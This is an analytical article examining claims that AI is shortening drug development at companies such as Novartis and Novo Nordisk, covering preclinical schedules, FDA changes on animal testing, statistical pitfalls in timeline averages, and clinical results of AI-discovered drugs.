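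Other tests, run at the same time, check for effects on the heart, lungs and nervous system, and for damage to genes. A test for gene mutations is generally enough if each volunteer will take a single dose, but repeated doses also call for a test for broken chromosomes. EUPATI (2015), a European project that explains drug development to patients, also lists studies of how the drug acts on its target and how much of it gets into the animals' blood.

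When the dosing ends, pathologists examine the animals' tissues and the team looks for the highest dose that caused no harm. That dose generally matters most in choosing the starting dose for people, so the team can't finish its trial plan without it.

### The filing and the 30 days

When the animal reports are ready, the team completes its IND and sends it to the FDA, which starts the 30-day wait. The agency doesn't usually send an approval letter when the wait ends. It can give permission sooner, according to WCG's *Can a protocol get IRB approval during the 30-day IND waiting period*, but a company can't count on that.

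If the FDA imposes a clinical hold, the wait depends on how quickly the company can answer its questions. Under a partial hold, some of the study can go ahead in the meantime, as UNC's *U.S. Investigational New Drug Application → IND Application Process* explains. (Some companies run their first trial abroad instead, where start-up can be faster.)

### A schedule for the kidney project

Neither M3(R2) nor the FDA's rules specify how long manufacturing, dose-finding, or writing the reports and the filing should take. In this invented schedule, only the four weeks of dosing and the review period follow from the rules and the team's choice of study. The other durations are round numbers that bring the total to 48 weeks, close to the 12-month norm.

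| Task | Weeks needed | Start (week) | End (week) | Does a short delay postpone the first dose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making the batch for the formal animal studies | 16 | 0 | 16 | Yes |
| Dose-finding in animals | 10 | 4 | 14 | No, it has 2 weeks to spare |
| Dosing rats and dogs in the formal studies | 4 | 16 | 20 | Yes |
| Analysis and reports | 16 | 20 | 36 | Yes |
| Making and testing the trial tablets | 18 | 16 | 34 | No, it has 2 weeks to spare |
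| Drafting the parts of the filing that don't need final results | 6 | 30 | 36 | Yes, unless the team starts earlier |
| Finishing the filing | 6 | 36 | 42 | Yes |
| FDA review | About 4 | 42 | 46 | Yes |
| Last preparations at the trial site | 2 | 46 | 48 | Yes |

Neither better molecule design by AI nor faster work can shorten the 28-day study or the FDA's 30-day review. Together they take 58 days, or about 16% of a year. Even if the other ten months or so shrank to nothing, preclinical development would still take about two months.

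The team could choose a 14-day animal study instead, which would bring the first dose forward by two weeks. But it couldn't then give people the drug for longer than 14 days until it had finished a longer animal study. For a kidney drug that patients might take for years, the extra study would probably add more time than the team had saved.

A microdose trial can bring the first human dose even earlier. In the simplest design, each volunteer takes at most 100 micrograms so that researchers can see where the drug goes in the body. Under M3(R2), such a trial needs only one single-dose safety study in one species, usually a rodent. Insilico's first human test of rentosertib was a microdose study, so its date doesn't show how quickly the company could have prepared for an ordinary trial.

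M3(R2) allows companies to shorten, postpone or skip particular studies, case by case, for life-threatening illnesses without an effective treatment, such as advanced cancer. All five projects that Recursion describes in detail are cancer drugs, so some may have reached the clinic faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What AI could shorten

AstraZeneca hopes to halve its manufacturing development time with a system called the AI Development Agent. Fierce Biotech reported that the system combines simulations with the company's data and in-house expertise, and that it could change how AstraZeneca develops synthetic drugs. Those would include a tablet like the kidney team's.

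Suppose the kidney team halved the time all its manufacturing takes. The batch for the formal studies would be ready in week 8 instead of week 16. But dose-finding would run until week 12, even if it started two weeks earlier because the first small amount of drug arrived sooner. The first human dose would therefore come four weeks earlier, an 8% saving on the whole stage. To save the full eight weeks, the team would also have to speed up dose-finding or do some of it before selecting the candidate.

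Automated drafting might save as much time. The seven drugmakers already use AI to prepare regulatory filings, but none of them gave a time saving for it in the story that Ya Libnan reprinted. On the kidney schedule, drafting the early parts of the filing faster saves no time, because the team still has to wait for the animal reports. If the team finished the filing two weeks after the reports arrived rather than six, the first dose would come four weeks earlier.

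AI could plausibly also shorten the 16 weeks of analysis and reports, for example by flagging abnormal tissue or writing first drafts. Halving that time would save only two weeks by itself, because the trial tablets wouldn't be ready until week 34. If manufacturing and finishing the filing also went faster, the first dose would move from week 48 to week 32, a cut of a third. AI would have to succeed at all three tasks to achieve this, and no company has reported saving time on any of them.

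The biggest benefit of AI at this stage might be fewer failures. In Paul and colleagues' model, 31% of candidates fail in preclinical development, and each failure may send the team to a backup compound or back to an earlier stage. If every failed candidate used up the full 12 months, companies would spend about 17 months of preclinical development for each drug that reached people. If AI halved the failure rate by spotting toxic molecules before the company selected them, the figure would fall to about 14 months. Individual studies would take just as long, so a company that averaged only its successful projects would see no improvement.

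### What the FDA has changed

Regulators could also shrink animal testing by asking for less of it. Congress made this easier in December 2022 with the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, which confirmed that companies can support an IND with alternatives to animal studies, according to RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives*.

In April 2025, the FDA announced a plan to replace animal testing for monoclonal antibodies and other drugs with methods more relevant to humans. Fierce Biotech reported that the agency planned to run a pilot program first and change its policies gradually. The FDA wanted animal studies to be the exception within three to five years. By FDA estimates that Reuters cited, safety testing for one antibody took an average of 144 monkeys or other primates at $50,000 each, which comes to $7.2 million per drug.

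The alternatives are called new approach methodologies, or NAMs. They include computer models, miniature organs grown from cells, and chips lined with living human cells. The FDA's list also includes tests on zebrafish and worms. So AI is only one of several ways to replace tests on mice or monkeys, and a company could benefit from the new policy without using AI.

The FDA followed the plan with draft guidance in December 2025 on using fewer primates to test certain antibodies. On 18 March 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *Innovation at the FDA*, 2026), it issued another draft on how to show that a NAM is reliable enough. Under this draft, companies should define exactly what the method is for, show that it is relevant to human biology and gives reproducible results, and explain how it helps the agency make a decision. But the FDA didn't endorse any specific method, and companies still have to submit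 safety data before testing a drug in people.

More than two months later, the FDA released a draft covering certain cancer drugs: biological drugs and conjugated products, in which a drug is chemically attached to another molecule. In some cases, the FDA would accept studies in one species instead of two, or a written risk assessment instead of a three-month primate study. The agency said this could shorten the time to human trials. The effect on the first dose may be small, because companies usually run rodent and non-rodent studies at the same time, so dropping one saves animals and money but not necessarily time. Three-month studies also tend to support longer dosing later on, as NC3Rs notes for biological drugs. The time saving is clearer when a drug has no biological activity in the animals, because the draft would then remove animal testing altogether.

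On 21 September 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaced terms like "animal tests" in its regulations with "nonclinical tests" and removed wording that could suggest animal testing was the only acceptable way to show that a drug was safe enough to try in people. The agency also published 25 examples of NAMs in use. The rule didn't ban animal studies or lower the standard of evidence. By late 2026, a company could offer the FDA an alternative to an animal study, but it still had to convince the agency that the alternative was good enough.

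In the autumn of 2026, Congress was considering a further bill, the FDA Modernization Act 3.0. *FDA Proposes Long-Awaited Drug Testing Update*, from the campaign group Species Unite, described the bill as close to passing and blamed the FDA for acting too slowly on the 2022 law.

Regulators in other countries may slow the change. Under M3(R2), an alternative can replace a standard test once all the regulators in the international group have accepted it. A company that plans trials in Europe and Japan might therefore run the animal study even if the FDA would accept something else. After the first year of the FDA's plan to reduce animal testing, a group of experts concluded that it had already made an impact but faced problems with scaling up and getting countries to agree (RAPS, *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*).

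Ending animal testing completely would, by itself, bring the kidney project's first dose forward by only two weeks, because the trial tablets wouldn't be ready until week 34. If the team also halved its manufacturing time, the first dose would come in week 29, 19 weeks earlier than on the original schedule, provided the replacement tests were finished by week 17. Manufacturing and animal testing run side by side, so most of the saving appears only when both get shorter. In this example, AI would speed up the manufacturing but a rule change would remove the animal studies, so AI alone would not account for all 19 weeks.

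### What would persuade regulators to ask for less

In the Financial Times interview, as 赵 reports it, Novartis chief executive Narasimhan said companies still have to test what a compound does in animals and then in people. He doesn't expect AI to remove that need soon.

Narasimhan said that if researchers could convince regulators that they can confidently predict how a drug will behave in the human body, regulators might relax their requirements, and AI could then speed up development much more. He also estimated that scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the body, which limits what AI models can learn to predict. That estimate can't be very precise, since nobody knows how much there is to understand, but the concern is reasonable because safety testing is partly a search for harms that nobody anticipated.

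The obvious way to show that a model predicts harm reliably is to compare its predictions with the results of animal and human studies of the same drugs. Companies will therefore probably have to keep running many of the tests they hope to replace while they build that evidence. The industry experts who spoke to Reuters in 2025 expected companies to combine fewer animal tests with more data from the new methods in the near future.

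## Could something other than AI explain the shorter times?

Novartis and Novo Nordisk may well be as fast as they say, but AI may not be the whole reason. A company's average time also depends on which projects it counts, which ones it chooses to start, and how many people and contractors work on each. Some of these factors changed in the same years that AI tools spread, so the timing alone doesn't show what caused the improvement.

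### Counting only the finished projects

Suppose a company starts ten projects on the same day, and they take 12, 16, 20 and so on up to 48 months to reach a drug candidate. The average is 30 months. After 22 months, only the three fastest have finished, and their average is 16 months. If the company compares that with the average for an older group of projects that moved at the same speed and have all finished, its timeline will seem to have nearly halved.

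The same effect could produce Marshall's numbers. Ten projects lasting 18, 22, 26 and so on up to 54 months would average 36 months, the same as Novartis's old average. If they all started together, the two finished after 22 months would average 20 months, and the four finished after 30 months would average 24. Both figures fall within Novartis's new average of 18 to 24 months.

Whether this happened depends on how Novartis chose which projects to average, which Reuters didn't report. If Novartis averaged only the projects it began after adopting its current AI tools, the distortion could be large. A project that began in May 2025 could appear in a November 2026 average only if it took 18 months or less.

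Novartis may instead have averaged every project that reached a candidate in 2026, whenever it began. That average includes the slow projects, so the distortion disappears as long as the company starts about the same number of projects each year. The average might understate the effect of new tools, because many of those projects would have spent their first year or two without them.

Growth causes a milder version of the same distortion. Suppose the company in the first example starts a group of ten projects every month, so that the projects finishing in any given month took 30 months on average. If it doubled the size of these groups 22 months ago, the quick projects from the larger groups are already finishing but the slow ones aren't, so this month's average is 27 months. That is a fall of about a tenth, so growth alone is unlikely to explain a fall as large as Novartis's.

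### A different mix of projects

A company can also shorten its average time by giving up on slow projects. If it dropped every project that had no candidate after 30 months, five of the original ten would still produce candidates, and the average would fall by a third, to 20 months.

In February 2026, a Novartis spokesperson confirmed that the company had discontinued six early clinical drugs, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novartis shakes up early pipeline with 6 culls*. Dropping those six wouldn't change the average time to a candidate, because they had already become candidates. But the spokesperson said a recent review had also ended some research projects. If these were slow, dropping them kept some long times out of Marshall's average.

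There is no evidence that this happened. The spokesperson didn't say how many research projects Novartis ended or how long they had been running, and gave the value of the medicines as the reason, not speed. Drug companies drop projects all the time, so dropping them lowers the average time only if a company drops more than before, or drops them sooner.

Companies do some of this pruning with AI. Robert Plenge of Bristol Myers Squibb told Reuters, in the story that Ya Libnan reprinted, that the company runs simulations based on its trial data to decide which molecules should progress. If software identifies hopeless projects early, AI helped lower the average, even if the surviving projects take as long as before.

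The type of drug also affects the timeline. *Beyond Efficiency*, a Boston Consulting Group report (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), estimates that Chinese companies take 24 to 36 months to get from the first laboratory work to the end of preclinical development for a cancer antibody that binds two targets, and 16 to 24 months for a drug made of small interfering RNA, which silences a gene. If a company working only on these two types went from one RNA project in five to four in five, its average, based on the midpoints of those ranges, would fall from 28 months to 22 with no change in how long either type takes.

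Easier targets would also shorten the times. McKinsey Global Institute's *Biopharma R&D* distinguishes innovators, which work on new biology, from fast followers, which wait for another company's trials to validate a target and then compete more on speed. If a rival had already shown that blocking the enzyme in the invented kidney project helps patients, the team could skip much of its early biology. None of the seven companies gave Reuters a breakdown of its projects by target or drug type.

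Finally, companies buy molecules from each other. In September 2026, Novo Nordisk agreed to a $2.6 billion deal for a preclinical drug from the Chinese company Hengrui (Waldron, 2026, *Novo agrees $2.6B deal*). Fangning Zhang of McKinsey says that multinationals increasingly rely on Chinese companies to take several molecules towards an IND, or through the first phase of trials, before the multinationals take over development.

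If the buyer records such a molecule as a new project, its time to a candidate could be very short. But a company would have to buy many molecules to match Novartis's improvement. If in-house projects still took 36 months and purchased ones took six, 40% of candidates would have to be purchases to bring the average down to 24 months, and 60% to reach 18. Novo's deal also came too late to explain much of what Novo told Reuters in November, and buying a molecule wouldn't reduce the number of design cycles on its other projects.

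### Nirmatrelvir, from first synthesis to first dose in under eight months

Drug companies were getting faster before the current AI tools existed. The average time from making a compound to first giving it to a person was 21 months shorter in the 2016 Tufts study than in the 2003 one, and every compound in the later study had entered human testing by 2007. Differences between the samples may account for some of the drop.

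A more extreme case is nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Pfizer's COVID-19 pill Paxlovid. Pfizer's chemists first made it on 22 July 2020, according to *How to Scale Up a Lifesaving Molecule in a Matter of Months* (Halford, 2023). The first human trial began less than seven months later, on 11 February 2021, according to a copy of its registry entry, *Study of PF-07321332 in Healthy Participants*.

The first dose may have come slightly later than that. Pfizer (2021) announced the trial on 23 March, and *Development of Oral Antiviral for COVID-19*, a set of Pfizer slides (Singh, 2023), also dates the trial from March. Even if the first volunteer took the drug on the day of the announcement, the interval was about eight months, roughly a quarter of the latest Tufts average.

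Pfizer also found the molecule quickly. In WNYC's *How Pfizer developed a COVID pill in record time*, Pfizer's Mikael Dolsten said it took four months and about 600 compounds. If Pfizer made all of them in those four months, it made about 150 a month, compared with about 60 for the conventional project that Recursion uses as its baseline.

In *Development of the Commercial Manufacturing Process for Nirmatrelvir in 17 Months* (Allais, Connor and colleagues, 2023), Pfizer's chemists explain how they kept up this pace. Normally a drug has to pass several internal reviews, where it competes with the company's other projects for staff and money. Pfizer treated nirmatrelvir as if it would succeed, and paid for later work before earlier results were in. For the animal safety studies and early trials, the chemists scaled up the discovery laboratory's own method to make a 12-kilogram batch.

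Pfizer also had a head start because it had worked on similar drugs for the first SARS virus in 2003 and reused a building block from that work. Another building block had been part of a hepatitis C drug that left the market in 2015, and the method for making that building block still existed.

Nirmatrelvir is an imperfect example of fast development without AI. Singh's slides describe machine-learning tools that helped chemists choose compounds, and Pfizer says AI and supercomputing helped bring Paxlovid to patients faster. But Pfizer's other projects presumably had access to the same tools, and nirmatrelvir still set a company record of 17 months from first synthesis to emergency authorization. Money, priority and earlier research are more likely to explain the difference.

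A company couldn't run its whole portfolio this way. Allais and colleagues write that the pace is "not viable for a standard development program" because it requires so much spending before anyone knows whether the drug works. But a milder version is possible, and Singh recommended that drug developers do more work in parallel at risk. If any of the seven companies did so after the pandemic, their projects would have sped up in the same years that they adopted AI.

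### Chinese companies and contract laboratories

Chinese companies provide better evidence about ordinary projects. McKinsey Global Institute compares a Chinese company and a global company that develop the same kind of antibody as fast followers. It estimates that the work from target identification through the IND takes the Chinese company about 36 months, a third less than the global company's 54.

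Its explanation is mostly about how people work and doesn't include AI. Chinese teams run steps in parallel, make decisions on less data, and work longer hours. Contract laboratories are close by, and senior managers step in quickly when work stalls. But the Chinese figure represents the best companies, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

Wu and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies take 50% to 70% of the US time to get from a hit to a drug candidate, and less than 70% for the safety studies and manufacturing work that follow. Applying the first range to the norm of 42 months from hit to candidate gives 21 to 29 months, not far from Novartis's new average. Wu and colleagues describe the Chinese companies' speed as "labor-driven" and treat AI as the next source of speed. Both consultancies' estimates are rough because they come from models, surveys and interviews rather than complete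 project records.

Western companies can get some of this speed by hiring Chinese contract firms. According to Wu and colleagues, the leading ones take 60% to 70% as long as their US and European competitors. If Novo's old eight-week cycle matched the pace of a Western contractor, sending all of its making and testing to one of these Chinese firms would have cut each cycle to about five or six weeks. Novo says its cycles now take four weeks. Outsourcing could therefore explain more than half of the reduction, although Reuters didn't report whether Novo had changed who does the work.

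It wouldn't explain the rest of the time Novo saved. Eight cycles of five or six weeks take about 40 to 48 weeks, compared with 12 weeks for Novo's three cycles.

Companies can also reach the first human dose sooner by choosing where to run the trial. PitchBook's *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape* (2026) gives an industry benchmark of 12 to 18 months saved by starting first-in-human trials in China rather than in the US. Not all of that saving can come from the step between the regulatory filing and the first dose, since the FDA's review takes only 30 days. Wu and colleagues' comparison suggests that this step takes a month or two longer in China. The benchmark probably includes faster patient recruitment once the trial is running, or faster work before the filing.

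Australia is another common choice, because most first trials there can begin after an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner, 2026) reported that in June 2026 US health officials planned reforms to persuade companies to start more early trials at home. But trial location can't explain Novartis's average or Novo's cycles, because both cover periods that end before the first human dose, though it would matter for a claim about the total time to reach the clinic.

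### The case for AI

Marshall compared Novartis with its own past, which removes many of the differences that make comparisons between companies unreliable. The company probably still has much the same laboratories, many of the same chemists, and similar standards for choosing a candidate to those it had a few years ago. But its mix of projects, its contractors and its willingness to spend money early could all have changed.

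Novo's reported drop from eight design cycles to three is harder to explain without better predictions. Contract laboratories and longer hours make each cycle shorter, but they don't help chemists predict which compounds will work. Wu and colleagues describe Chinese teams as running more cycles, each faster, whereas a good model should let a team run fewer.

Other changes can also reduce the number of cycles. Projects with easy targets need fewer cycles and tend to finish early, so a company that counted only finished projects would also see a lower number. The table shows how each explanation would usually affect three figures that a company could publish.

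| Explanation | Number of cycles | Length of each cycle | Compounds made per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | Lower | About the same | Lower |
| Contract laboratories or longer hours | The same or higher | Lower | The same or higher |
| Larger batches | Lower | The same or higher | The same or higher |
| Easier targets | Lower | About the same | Lower |
| Counting only finished projects | Lower | About the same | Lower |

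Novo's cycles became both fewer and shorter, so more than one thing probably changed. If Novo also published how many compounds it makes per candidate, outsiders could tell whether larger batches explain the reduction. Easier targets would be harder to rule out, but the targets would have to be much easier to cut the number of cycles from eight to three. AI therefore probably explains a good part of Novo's reduction. The case for AI is weaker at Novartis, because Marshall gave only a total duration, and every explanation in the table except larger batches could easily shorten that.

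### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would cover every project the company approved in two periods, one before it adopted its AI tools and one after, including projects that failed or are still running. For each project, the company would record the dates of the same events, such as approval, first confirmed hit, candidate selection and first human dose. It would compare small molecules with small molecules and antibodies with antibodies, separate new targets from proven ones, and leave out purchased molecules.

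The simplest way to account for unfinished projects is to compare new and older projects at the same age. In the first example, three of the ten new projects had a candidate after 22 months. If three of ten older projects also had one after 22 months, the company hasn't become faster, whatever the average time for finished projects.

This comparison also works when a company drops its slow projects, as long as the dropped projects still count in the total. If the company drops none, five of the ten projects reach a candidate within 28 months. If it drops the other five at 30 months, the share that finished within 28 months is still half. The average time for finished projects falls from 30 months to 20, but the comparison correctly shows no gain in speed.

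Real projects start at different times, so some are too young to compare in this way. Medical researchers have the same problem when they estimate survival times while some patients are still alive, and they often use the Kaplan–Meier method. Applied to drug projects, it calculates the share still unfinished at each age, using only projects that have been running long enough to count at that age.

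Suppose a company has five projects. One reached its candidate after 16 months and another after 20. The other three are still running after 10, 18 and 24 months. Four of the five had run for at least 16 months, and one of those finished at that point, so an estimated three-quarters of projects take longer than 16 months. Only two were still being followed at 20 months, and one of them finished then. This halves the remaining share:

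*share unfinished after 20 months = 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8*

By this estimate, the median project takes 20 months, while the two finished projects average 18. Five projects are far too few for a reliable answer, but the method uses the information from all of them. It assumes that the unfinished projects will finish at about the same rate as the others. A company that drops its slow projects should therefore count them as never reaching a candidate, rather than as still running.

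Even a careful before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that changed in the meantime. The best test would be to assign similar projects at random to teams with and without the new tools, but few companies would want to withhold tools they believe in.

A gradual rollout could provide a weaker test. Sanofi, for example, expects to need more time to extend its approach beyond the disease areas where it has the most data. If the average time to a candidate fell from 36 months to 20 in areas with the tools, and from 36 to 30 in areas without them, something other than AI probably saved six months in both, leaving ten months that AI might explain. The company would also need to check that timelines in both groups had been changing at the same rate before the rollout, because the areas with the most data may also have the most experienced teams.

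## How much sooner would a medicine reach patients?

By Novartis's figures, faster early research would bring a medicine to patients one to two years sooner, in a process that takes about twelve years. The company hopes to save four years in total, so at least two would have to come from later stages, where companies mostly describe AI savings in weeks.

### Two years out of twelve

Narasimhan expects AI to cut the average development time from twelve years to eight within a decade. The twelve years run from the start of research to approval, according to the Liberty Times' *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！* (2026), a Taiwanese report of the same Financial Times interview. Saving two of the four years before human trials would shorten the total by 17%.

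Novartis expects to save at most two years early on. Marshall's average fell by 12 to 18 months, which is 8% to 13% of twelve years. The percentages are similar using PhRMA's figure of 10 to 15 years, which Ya Libnan reprints without saying when that period begins. Two years would be 13% to 20% of it, and 12 to 18 months would be 7% to 15%.

Suppose the invented kidney project began in May 2025, preclinical development takes a year, and trials and approval take eight. If the team takes three years to find a candidate, Novartis's old average, doctors could prescribe the tablet in May 2037. If it takes 18 months, doctors could prescribe it in November 2035. An 18-month difference matters a great deal to someone whose kidneys are failing, but few patients outside a trial will benefit from today's faster discovery before the mid-2030s.

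Patients get the full benefit of faster discovery only if the drug is not delayed later. Recursion's cancer drug REC-4539 took 22 months to reach candidate selection. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey, reports that Recursion paused the drug in May 2025 while trimming its pipeline, and that a new phase I trial began in April 2026. If the 22 months started at a hit, the project was 20 months ahead of the norm before the pause, which used up more than half of that lead.

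### Where the other two years could come from

If Novartis saves the full two years before human trials, it still has to cut the remaining eight years to six. If it saves only Marshall's 12 to 18 months, it has to cut another two and a half to three years.

Companies report much smaller savings from using AI in trials. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026) describes a Tufts analysis of a trial-monitoring AI agent applied to an unnamed cancer drug program in phases II and III. Tufts estimated that such agents shorten the clinical development of cancer drugs by about ten weeks, roughly a tenth of the two years Novartis needs.

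In January 2026, seven large drugmakers and six smaller companies said AI was taking weeks off tasks like finding trial participants and drafting regulatory documents (Farhat, 2026, *AI Reshapes Drug Development Workflows, But Breakthrough Molecules Still Elusive*). Novartis, for example, used AI to choose sites for a 14,000-person trial of its cholesterol drug Leqvio, cutting a process that typically took four to six weeks to a two-hour meeting. A Novartis spokesperson said such savings can add up to months over a whole program.

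GSK has a more ambitious goal of speeding up all its clinical trials by 15% with AI and other digital tools. A 15% cut to all eight years after the first human dose would save about 14 months. That estimate is generous, since some of those years go to regulatory review, and it still leaves Novartis ten months short.

Better administration can't save much more than this because much of a trial is spent waiting to see what the drug does. Insilico's planned phase III trial of rentosertib, its drug for scarred lungs, gives each patient 52 weeks of treatment. To save years, companies would probably have to run fewer or shorter trials, and regulators would have to agree.

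### The year Sanofi saved on lunsekimig

Companies usually give patients several different doses of a new drug before choosing one for the large final trials. Sanofi says it has already skipped that study for its asthma drug lunsekimig, and it credits an AI-enabled approach.

The year or more that Sanofi saved on a dose-selection study would have been part of the eight years of trials and approval, because such a study involves people. Reuters nevertheless included the saving in a story about early-stage work, and described Sanofi's approach as a way to "translate early biology into clinical decisions".

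The year saved on lunsekimig is half of what Novartis would still need to save after its best early saving, so the drug is a more useful example for Narasimhan's twelve-to-eight goal than for the claim in the story's opening sentence. But it is only one drug, and the saving depends on a comparison with a study that Sanofi never ran. Skipping the study is also risky, because if Sanofi has chosen the wrong dose, a large trial could fail or need repeating, which could easily add more than a year.

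### Should a halving already show in the number of drugs in trials?

Reuters reported that researchers identified 129 AI-enabled drug candidates across 69 companies in March 2026, up from around 117 eight months earlier. That 10% growth looks slow if AI has halved the time needed to reach the clinic.

The earlier figure matches *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a study that Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented to the American Society of Clinical Oncology in 2026. IntuitionLabs reports that they found 117 drugs at 63 companies, and that 60 of the drugs had completed phase I but only eight had completed phase II. However, IntuitionLabs dates the data to 1 December 2025, three or four months before March rather than eight. If that date is right, the count grew at least twice as fast as Reuters implied.

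The definition of "AI-enabled" matters even more than the date. IntuitionLabs counts any use of machine learning in choosing a target, designing a molecule or improving a trial. By that definition, a drug that chemists discovered by conventional methods would count if AI had helped plan its trial. But the total is too small to include every project on which large drugmakers say they have used AI. Sanofi alone expects AI to speed up more than 100 programs.

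Other counts also depend heavily on such choices. For 2023, *Technological and industrial trends in China’s pharmaceutical sector* gives 67 AI-assisted drugs in clinical stages, while *Development and application of artificial intelligence in traditional Chinese medicine* gives 102. IntuitionLabs cites a tracker that puts the number at roughly two dozen in late 2023 and more than 173 in early 2026. The tracker's 2023 figure is only about a quarter of the 102 reported for the same year, which casts doubt on the sevenfold rise.

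Even a perfect count in March 2026 would have come too early. A project that began in May 2025 and reached its candidate in 18 months would still need about a year of preclinical development, so it would enter human trials around November 2027. Haque's forecast of a sharp rise within one to three years fits that schedule. TD Cowen's Brendan Smith gave a similar estimate in January, telling Reuters that investors might need another one to three years before they could measure how AI had begun to speed up drug development.

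The rise may also be temporary. If a company starts ten projects a year and new tools shorten each one from 36 months to 18, the first fast projects finish at the same time as slow ones that began 18 months earlier. The company's output doubles for 18 months, until the last slow project finishes, and then returns to its old level. To keep producing more candidates, the company has to use the time it saved to start more projects each year.

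The total number of drugs in development is a poor test too. BioSpace's *Pharma Pipeline Stalls for First Time in Decades* reports that the data firm Citeline thinks the pipeline has probably been fairly flat over the past few years. If that total includes projects that haven't reached human trials, faster discovery could make it smaller, because each project would be counted for less time.

Haque told Reuters he doesn't expect AI drugs to be "approved any quicker", because human trials and regulators are still bottlenecks. A medicine that entered trials sooner could still reach patients sooner, even if the trials and review took as long as before. Haque also said he doesn't know whether AI drugs will succeed more often than others, which may matter more than how quickly they are developed.

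### Is it better to go faster or to fail less?

Novartis hopes to raise the share of drugs that succeed in clinical trials from 8%, the industry average, to 12%. That would reduce the number of drugs a company has to put into trials for each one that regulators approve from 12.5 to 8.3.

Paul and colleagues' model can show what that is worth compared with faster discovery. It also gives each stage a cost, and adds a return for investors of 11% a year, so money spent early costs more:

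*cost per approved drug = the sum, over all stages, of projects needed × cost per project × 1.11^(years until launch)*

Each approval requires about 24 projects to start and between eight and nine drugs to enter human trials, at a total cost of $1.78 billion. The table shows how that cost changes if discovery gets faster or cheaper, or if more drugs pass phase II, which usually gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works.

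| Change | Cost per approved drug | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.78 billion | None |
| Discovery takes half as long | $1.72 billion | 3% |
| Discovery takes half as long and costs half as much | $1.41 billion | 21% |
| Phase II success rises from 34% to 50% | $1.33 billion | 25% |

Paul and colleagues reported the phase II result, and the other two reductions come from applying their formula to faster discovery. Halving discovery time saves 27 months but hardly lowers the cost, because the company still pays for the same work and saves only some of the return on money spent in discovery. If more drugs pass phase II, the company needs fewer projects at every stage up to that point. Raising the phase II success rate from 34% to 50% is almost the same proportional improvement as Novartis's goal of raising its rate from 8% to 12%, so meeting that goal could cut the cost of a new drug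 by about a quarter.

Bender and Cortés-Ciriano made this argument in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021). They simulated improvements in speed, cost and failure rates, and found that fewer clinical failures were worth several times as much as faster or cheaper work. They concluded that AI should mainly help companies choose better targets and compounds to pursue.

The model leaves out some benefits of speed, such as the value to a patient of getting treatment two years earlier, or to a company of reaching the market before its rival. But it shows why a drugmaker might reasonably prefer a slower project with a better chance of success.

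Delphi Digital, which writes for investors, argues instead that AI can pay off without improving clinical success rates, as long as it makes each attempt faster and cheaper. The table partly supports this. If AI halved both the length and the cost of discovery, a company could get 26% more approved drugs for the same money, almost as many as it would get from the improvement in phase II. Lower costs are plausible, since Insilico and Recursion both make far fewer compounds than a conventional project. But companies also have to pay for the AI.

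This has a limit, because even free and instantaneous discovery would remove only 38% of the cost in Paul and colleagues' model. More attempts would also require more trials and more patients, and most of the extra drugs would still fail.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), an analysis of companies built around AI, found that 80% to 90% of their molecules succeeded in phase I, which mainly tests safety. The paper presents this result as a sign that AI is good at designing or finding molecules with drug-like properties. The success rate in phase II was only about 40%, according to IntuitionLabs.

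The 2024 analysis described the 40% success rate as comparable to historic averages, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites a PitchBook report that puts the current industry average at 29%. PitchBook also noted that these companies had completed only ten clinical trials. If all ten were phase II trials, then four succeeded. With a true success rate of 29%, four or more of ten trials would succeed by chance about a third of the time.

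The phase I advantage would be valuable if it lasted. In Paul and colleagues' model, 54% of drugs pass phase I, and raising that to 85% would cut the cost per approved drug by 23%. But companies partly decide which drugs move on to phase II, and a small company with only one or two drugs has a strong reason to advance them. If it advances drugs that a larger company would have dropped, its phase II results should eventually get worse.

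IQVIA (2026), a research and data company, studied a small group of programs whose use of AI it had verified. It found that AI-enabled drugs succeeded in phase II about as often as others, so they don't seem to be reaching the clinic faster at the expense of quality. Too few had moved on from phase III for a useful comparison, and success rates across the industry hadn't changed from the year before.

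The individual results are mixed, and the encouraging ones come from small trials. Recursion's REC-4881, for a disease that fills the bowel with polyps, reduced the polyps by a median of 43% after 13 weeks, but only 12 patients could be evaluated and the trial had no placebo group. Iambic's cancer drug IAM1363 shrank tumors in 28% of 18 patients. IntuitionLabs also lists several failures. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment missed its goals for itch and inflammation in a trial of 91 adults, and Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that an ALS drug from Verge Genomics failed to get past an early-stage trial.

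A quickly designed drug can also be dropped to save money. In October 2025, Bristol Myers Squibb dropped EXS4318, which came from an 11-month design project with Exscientia, as part of a cost-cutting program.

By July 2026, industry trackers knew of no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval, although the agency doesn't record whether a company used AI. The most advanced candidates include GB-0895, an asthma antibody from Generate:Biomedicines. The first of its two phase III trials, which will enroll about 1,600 patients in total, started in December 2025. The company's chief executive said the drug had reached phase III within four years. IntuitionLabs describes a phase I trial in 96 patients but no phase II trial, which might explain some of the speed.

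Rentosertib has better published evidence. In a phase IIa trial of 71 patients in China, the average amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 milliliters after 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters on placebo. The true gain on the highest dose could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 186 milliliters. In that group, 67% completed the treatment, compared with 88% on placebo, and seven patients in the trial stopped because of liver problems.

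Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to rentosertib. In July 2026 it registered a phase III trial of the drug in 320 patients, with an estimated start date of 30 August. Even if every patient had enrolled on that day, the 52 weeks of treatment would last until the end of August 2027, six and a half years after Insilico chose the molecule.
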